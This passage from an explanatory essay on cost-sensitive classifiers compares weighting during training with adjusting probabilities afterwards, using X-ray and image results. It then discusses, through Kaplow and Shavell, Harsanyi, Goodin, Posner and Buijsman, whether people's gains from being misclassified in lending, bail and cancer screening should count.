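adjusted probability = 99 × p / (99 × p + 1 − p)

If the model gives a patient a 1% chance of pneumonia, the adjusted figure is 50%. Above that, the classifier diagnoses pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues used both methods to train deep neural networks on chest X-rays, and transformers (a newer type of network) on two collections of small photographs. In each test they put the extra weight on one class and trained the model five times with each method. The table gives the average weighted loss on new images. This loss penalizes poor probability estimates and counts the chosen class 99 times as much as any other, so lower is better.

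| Class with extra weight | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Lung infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats (10 classes of photo) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% |
| Maple trees (100 classes of photo) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% |

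Applying the weights afterwards was better in every case. For every class except lung infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of the other method. The final decisions improved less than the probabilities, which makes sense because a better probability changes a decision only if it crosses the cutoff. The weighted measure of correct decisions rose by 5.8% for pneumonia, 2.3% for collapsed lungs and 0.9% for maple trees, and barely changed for the other three classes.

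Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two things a classifier learns in training: how to tell images apart and what to decide about them. The weights are right for learning what to decide, but they can make the classifier worse at telling images apart. The table shows the best output for a model trained with 99-to-1 weights.

| True chance of pneumonia | Best output with 99-to-1 weights |
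|---|---|
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 99.9% |

A model that learns to distinguish a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia from one with a 90% chance changes its output by less than one percentage point, so training rewards it very little for finding the features that separate them, even though those features might also help with harder cases. The reward is larger than usual when the chances are very low, so Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training might work better for some problems.

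The result is more convincing than the explanation. Only about one in 330 of the training X-rays showed pneumonia, but with 99-to-1 weights those images carried nearly a quarter of the total weight. A model that relies so heavily on them could do worse simply because it learns their quirks. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical explanation because, without the adjustment after training, unweighted training did worse than weighted training. But that comparison shows only that the adjustment is necessary, not why the weighted models learned less.

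The experiments covered only two kinds of task and mostly one set of weights, so they also can't show that weighting during training is always a mistake. Elkan conjectured in 2001 that it would make little difference compared with applying the costs to the decision, and for some tasks he may be right. Even then, adding the payoffs after training avoids having to train a new model when they change, for example because a treatment becomes safer.

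It also works for payoffs of either sign. If p is the chance that someone is truly positive, the positive decision is better for her when

p × (−λ) + (1 − p) × γ > 0

The clinic's patient (λ = −10, γ = −1) is better off with treatment if the chance of disease is above 9%. The loan applicant with good credit (λ = −5, γ = −3) is better off with a loan if her chance of repaying is above 37.5%. The applicant with poor credit (λ = −5, γ = 2) is always better off with a loan. The same model can be used for all three if its probabilities are right. For example, about 10% of the people to whom it gives a 10% chance should turn out to be positive.

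A lender that has such a model will still decide by its own payoffs unless something makes it do otherwise. The lender that earns 2 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default needs a 60% chance of repayment to break even, so it would refuse an applicant with good credit and a 50% chance of repaying, although the loan would be worth 1 to her on average.

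## Should a wish to be misclassified count?

A lender that based its decisions on applicants' payoffs would have to count what a woman with poor credit gains from a loan she won't repay. Whether her gain should count is a moral question that the formula can't settle. The answer may differ for three people who are all better off because somebody doesn't know the truth about them. A court's risk tool has rated a defendant low-risk, but he will badly injure someone if a judge releases him. A patient's scan missed a tumour that would never have harmed her. A borrower who went bankrupt eleven years ago is still slightly risky, but lenders can't tell because the law made the credit bureau delete the record.

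### Counting every gain and loss

The simplest policy is to count every wish. The legal scholars Kaplow and Shavell (2003), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argue that governments should choose policies only by their effects on people's well-being, which includes anything a person values. If someone feels better knowing that a vicious criminal got the punishment he deserved, they would count that feeling, but they would give justice no weight of its own. They leave open how to weigh one person's well-being against another's.

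Counting the defendant's gain doesn't mean releasing him, because his freedom must be weighed against his victim's injuries. For a serious assault, the injuries will usually outweigh his freedom, but for lesser crimes his freedom can outweigh the harm to the victim. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a certain crime or spend a certain time in jail. They concluded that even a short stay in jail does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing risk tool can identify people that dangerous.

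Suppose people think a month in jail is as bad as a burglary is for its victim. Jailing ten defendants for a month to stop the one who would commit a burglary then does ten times as much harm as it prevents. Even jailing only the burglar would do as much harm as it prevents, so the total harm to him and his victim would be the same if the tool missed him.

The patient's gain costs nobody anything, except perhaps a surgeon's fee, but the former bankrupt's gain comes mostly from other borrowers. By Jansen and colleagues' estimates, others lose about $1.03 for each dollar that former bankrupts gain. If a dollar is worth the same to everybody, deleting the bankruptcy record does slightly more harm than good. It does more good than harm if a dollar is worth more than about 3% extra to a former bankrupt than to the people who pay.

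Kaplow and Shavell's main argument is that any principle that gives weight to something besides welfare will sometimes make everyone worse off. In a society where everybody causes accidents as often as they suffer them, and people are otherwise identical, any change in the law affects everyone in the same way. If the just law differs from the one that is best for welfare, the just law must therefore be worse for everyone. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, answered an earlier version by pointing out that a theory of fairness can give priority to the rule "never make everyone worse off". Fairness then matters only when people's interests conflict, as the defendant's and his victim's do.

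Some gains, though, seem like they shouldn't count at all. Chang discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who compares a government that gives some of a rich man's money to a poorer man with one that lets the poorer man torture the rich one for pleasure. If both policies change the two men's utility by the same amounts, a score based only on utility will be the same for both.

Classifiers can raise the same problem. Suppose a landlord's screening tool correctly predicts that a minority family would be good tenants. The flat is worth 100 to the family, but 60 prejudiced neighbours would each gain 2 if the landlord refused them, so a refusal would give the neighbours 120 in total and deprive the family of 100. The philosopher R. M. Hare replied to such examples that real people's hatred is never intense enough to outweigh the suffering. But as Chang notes, the hatred needn't be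 intense if enough people share it.

### Leaving some wishes out

The economist Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, would ignore the neighbours. He is a utilitarian, but he excludes preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the sum. He argues that our duty to help other people get what they want comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite.

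Wanting a loan that you may not repay is not antisocial by Harsanyi's list. The borrower wants a working car, and the lender's loss is a side effect. One test is whether she would be just as happy if a charity repaid the lender. She would, but a man who borrowed from his brother in order to ruin him would be less happy if the brother were repaid.

Most dangerous defendants' wishes would also count if malicious wishes were excluded, because these defendants mainly want to go home. If a defendant wants to go home so that he can attack his former wife, Harsanyi would exclude his wish to hurt her but still count his wish to be free, though her injuries would outweigh it. Excluding malice therefore changes little for the people being classified and mostly removes the wishes of bystanders.

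Excluding preferences that come from ill will also leaves in those that come from greed. Someone who borrows with no intention of repaying may bear the lender no ill will. Harsanyi mentions the philosopher Leonard Nelson's broader proposal to count only legitimate interests, but notes that Nelson gave no clear criterion for them.

Harsanyi's second filter, which matters more for the patient, separates the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. A patient who pays for a thyroid scan wants her doctor to find any tumour she has. If she knew that her tumour was harmless, she would want the doctor to miss it. Harsanyi would therefore count her wish to be misclassified, even though she has never consciously had it.

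The same filter could count against a borrower who overestimates her chance of repaying, since with better information she might prefer a refusal. This is dangerous because somebody else has to work out what she would want, and a lender that turns her down to protect its profits can always claim it was protecting her.

In *Laundering preferences* (1986), Goodin looks to a person's other wishes for reasons to disregard one of them. The reason most relevant to lending is what he calls reciprocal forbearance. People may agree to give up wishes when others would lose more than they themselves would gain, provided everyone else does the same. Suppose a mistaken loan is worth $1,000 to the borrower but costs the lender $3,000, which it recovers from its other customers. People who could end up as either the borrower or one of those customers would do well to agree that nobody's wish for such a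 loan counts. They would have much less reason to agree to this for old bankruptcies, where others lose only slightly more than former bankrupts gain.

Another of Goodin's reasons is that people have wishes about their wishes. A man who keeps taking out payday loans may want to stop wanting them, and ignoring his wish for the next one respects what he wants for himself. Goodin extends this to people who never say they want to change their wishes. He uses Gerald Dworkin's example of a driver who understands the risks and still won't wear a seat belt, although his own plans depend on staying healthy. A borrower who hopes to buy a house in three years is in a similar position if defaulting now would make that impossible.

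Goodin would rather ignore objectionable wishes than use the more common method of giving people rights that block the worst outcomes. A law against discrimination would get the minority family their flat. But if officials had first counted the neighbours' dislike as a reason against letting the family in, that would already be an insult, whatever the officials then decided.

### Can anyone deserve a prediction?

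Many people would say the defendant's gain shouldn't count because he doesn't deserve it. On this view, everyone deserves the decision that fits the truth about them, and an error in someone's favour is like an exam mark they didn't earn.

Discounting a wish to be misclassified because the person doesn't deserve the benefit makes most sense when the person has already chosen their true class. An honest taxpayer has earned the acceptance of her return, and a cheat has no grounds for complaint if the tax office catches him. The argument makes no sense for a patient with a tumour. Nobody deserves a tumour or a diagnosis, so desert gives no reason to begrudge her the benefit of a missed diagnosis.

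Predictions of behaviour are harder, because the defendant hasn't yet committed the crime for which the court would detain him. Narayanan calls risk-based detention a form of "precrime" and describes, without endorsing, the objection that it fails to respect people as responsible agents. Even if the tool could correctly predict that this man will attack someone, he hasn't yet done anything to deserve jail for it. Although he doesn't deserve the low-risk score either, the reason to detain him is to protect his victim, not to give him what he deserves.

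Youth makes a new arrest more likely, but it is also a reason to blame a defendant less, so an accurate risk score for a 19-year-old can lead to harsher treatment than he deserves. Narayanan cites research by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac on judges who override risk scores, often for moral reasons such as the lower culpability of young defendants.

Some scoring methods use "deserved" as shorthand for a loan that the borrower would repay. But a woman who will default because her employer is about to close has done nothing to deserve a refusal, even if refusing her makes sense for the lender. People can deserve a prediction only to the extent that it depends on their own choices and they had a fair chance to choose differently.

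A lender can't tell from the bankruptcy record alone whether the former bankrupt spent recklessly or had a hospital bill she couldn't pay. Even if she was reckless, it doesn't follow that she should be penalized for the rest of her life; a prison sentence ends even though the person did commit the crime.

Kaplow and Shavell doubt that desert should have any weight. They review the case for retributive justice from Aristotle onwards and find metaphors, such as restoring a moral balance, but no convincing reason. They also object that retributive theories usually start with a criminal whom the police have already caught, and so tend to overlook the many who escape and the effect of punishment on crime. If they are right, desert is useful only as a rough guide to incentives. On that view, we should reward honest taxpayers because doing so encourages honesty, but rewards and penalties cannot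 affect whether a tumour is harmless.

### Choosing before you know your class

People might also judge a classifier from behind the veil of ignorance. Kaplow and Shavell use this kind of test to expose self-serving rules. A strong man might favour "might makes right", but not if he had to assume that he would be the weaker one just as often.

A defendant who knows he is dangerous wants a lenient risk tool. Someone who could turn out to be either the defendant or the victim would first ask how many assaults the leniency would cause. Stevenson and Mayson's survey nearly puts people in this position by asking them to compare the two roles. Someone who didn't know whether her tumour was harmless or dangerous might choose a scan that missed more of both kinds, if dangerous tumours were rare enough.

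Under this test, the former bankrupt's best argument is that deleting records works as insurance. Suppose one borrower in ten will go bankrupt, and a bankruptcy on file adds $300 a year to a borrower's interest. If credit bureaus delete the record, lenders charge every borrower $31 more. Each borrower's expected cost rises from $30 to $31, but nobody has to pay $300. Borrowers who dislike risk would pay the extra dollar to avoid that possibility.

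This insurance becomes a worse deal if it makes people careless. If 15% of borrowers go bankrupt instead of 10%, lenders have to charge everyone about $46. Borrowers would then pay $16 more than the old expected cost to avoid a one-in-ten chance of paying $300, and many would refuse. Keeping the record for several years before deleting it reduces this problem, much as a deductible does in ordinary insurance.

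People who would have agreed in advance may still object later. Kornhauser (2003) argues that judging an institution beforehand can conflict with judging it afterwards, and that Kaplow and Shavell can't remove this conflict by counting people's concern for rights among their preferences. A woman who pays the extra $31 for forty years and never goes bankrupt may feel cheated at 60 by a bargain she would have accepted at 20. It is even harder to justify the charge to someone who was never uncertain, such as a cautious borrower on a steady pension, because the deletion raises her rate without giving her any insurance.

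### Does hiding a bankruptcy amount to fraud?

In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act protects borrowers from false records by requiring credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". It also protects them from some true ones, because in most cases it forbids bureaus to report bankruptcies that are more than ten years old.

The Act also lets people dispute mistakes in their own files. A borrower has reason to dispute a default that wasn't hers, but no reason to report a real one that is missing from her file. Disputes therefore tend to remove errors that hurt borrowers and leave those that help them.

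In 1978, when the time limit for bankruptcies was fourteen years, the legal scholar Posner attacked the limits in *An Economic Theory of Privacy* as "an extraordinary intervention in the credit process". He argued that we don't let sellers misdescribe their goods, and that people also "sell" themselves to employers, lenders and future spouses. If people hide discrediting facts, others make deals with them that they would otherwise have refused or made on different terms. Posner thought the Act's limits would be justified only if credit bureaus regularly passed on information too old to be useful to lenders, and he saw no reason to think that they did.

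Posner later called such concealment "a species of fraud" and held that the law shouldn't help people hide their medical history from insurers (Econlib, 2005).

Posner does defend some secrecy. He opposes eavesdropping, because people who fear that someone is listening speak less freely. He would also let a company keep a trade secret, because otherwise it would have less reason to develop anything worth keeping secret. But he sees a good case for making a homeowner tell buyers about hidden defects, since she learned of them just by living there. A past bankruptcy is more like the hidden defects than the trade secret.

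The comparison with fraud doesn't fit the patient or the defendant, who hid nothing. The scan and the risk tool misclassified them. It also fits the former bankrupt less well than it first appears. A cheated buyer has a false belief about what he is buying. A lender knows that credit bureaus delete old bankruptcies, so although it can't tell which clean files belong to former bankrupts, it knows that some do and can set its rates accordingly. Borrowers who never went bankrupt then pay a little more, which may be unfair to them, but nobody has deceived the lender.

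Posner's condition for deleting records is also too strict. Information can be useful to every lender and still make borrowers worse off on average, just as customers who dislike risk can lose when insurers learn who is likely to make a claim.

Posner discusses a contrary view from an unpublished paper by Kent Greenawalt and Eli Noam, who argued that people need an opportunity to "make a new start". He replies that they present privacy as a right but defend it by its usefulness, and that they ignore secrecy's most useful effect, encouraging investment. Neither point shows that they are wrong about new starts. The investment argument may even support their view, because a former bankrupt has more reason to train for a better job or start another business if lenders will eventually treat her like anyone else.

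*Posner on privacy*, a set of Pomona College course notes, gives a different reply, that Posner treats privacy only as a means to other things and leaves out its value in itself. Posner does this openly, because he thinks economics can't analyse tastes. The reply helps a former bankrupt who doesn't want strangers to know about her bankruptcy, but not one who only wants a cheaper loan.

Posner also had support from people who didn't share his economics. In a letter to the magazine that published the article, the law professor Charles Fried objected to a broad new right of privacy because it would let the state control what people do with facts they had learned legitimately. He also thought the right was so vague that pressure groups and political judges could easily manipulate it. This second objection hardly applies to the Fair Credit Reporting Act, since a ten-year limit is not vague.

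### Looking at the worst off

All these ways of deciding whose gains count require knowing what a classifier's decisions do to people. Narayanan argues that a classifier's statistical properties reveal little about this. One of his examples is Kentucky, where introducing risk scores helped white defendants more than Black defendants, which nobody could have predicted from the tool's error rates. This happened because judges in mostly white rural counties responded by easing bail more than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more racially biased than the judges had been. Within any one county, Black and white defendants gained about equally.

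Correct predictions can also differ greatly in value. Narayanan describes two students who are both likely to drop out of college, one because she is failing and the other because he plans to start a company. A tool that flags both is right about both, but academic counselling will help the first far more than the second.

Narayanan also draws on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that people can't rank values such as freedom and security in the abstract, and find out what they prefer only by choosing between actual policies. This is a problem for any welfare score that needs values for λ and γ in advance. It may be better to show people two classifiers with their likely results and ask which they would choose, as the researchers did with patients in the bowel cancer experiment.

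Buijsman proposes judging classifiers by how they affect the worst off, following Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the least advantaged. A designer should find out which kind of error most affects that group's welfare and accept a less accurate classifier if it leaves the group better off.

Buijsman applies this to an experiment with mortgage data by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, who trained a classifier to treat Black applicants more equally.

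| | Ordinary classifier | Fairer classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in approval rates | 17.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Black applicants approved | 4,722 | 12,494 |
| Average loan to a Black applicant | $258,280 | $163,820 |

The fairer classifier does very well on approval rates, but its overall false positive rate rose by 362%. Buijsman suspects that so many of the new borrowers would default that Black applicants could be worse off as a group. The experiment didn't measure that, so we can't tell from the figures which classifier is better by his standard.

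In lung cancer screening, Buijsman expects missed cases to do more harm than false alarms, as long as doctors confirm the diagnosis before starting treatment. He would accept fewer correct diagnoses overall if the worst-off patients got better care. By "worst off" he means the poorest people in society, not the sickest.

This standard doesn't always favour the person who gains from an error. It may not favour former bankrupts, for example. When Chile deleted its default records, the biggest losers were people with clean records who tended to be poor. If they were worse off than the people whose defaults disappeared, the standard counts against the deletion. It may be impossible to say whether the defendant or his victim is worse off, since both may come from the same poor neighbourhood. In South Korea, thyroid diagnoses were most common among the richest people, so a standard concerned only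 with the poorest would give little weight to sparing them needless surgery, even though doing so would make nobody worse off.

In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objects that judging by the worst off alone leads to absurd decisions. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a scan that saved 10,000 people from a needless operation if the scan also cost the poorest patient one dollar. Harsanyi argues that people who didn't know their place in society would instead choose whatever gave them the highest expected utility. Buijsman's version of the rule is less extreme because he considers the overall effect on a group, but a small loss to the poorest group could still outweigh a large gain to everyone else.

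Buijsman himself is more concerned about missing information. Designers often don't know how well off the worst off are now, let alone how a new algorithm will affect them years later. He thinks they should choose by their best estimate anyway, and accept that they will sometimes get it wrong.
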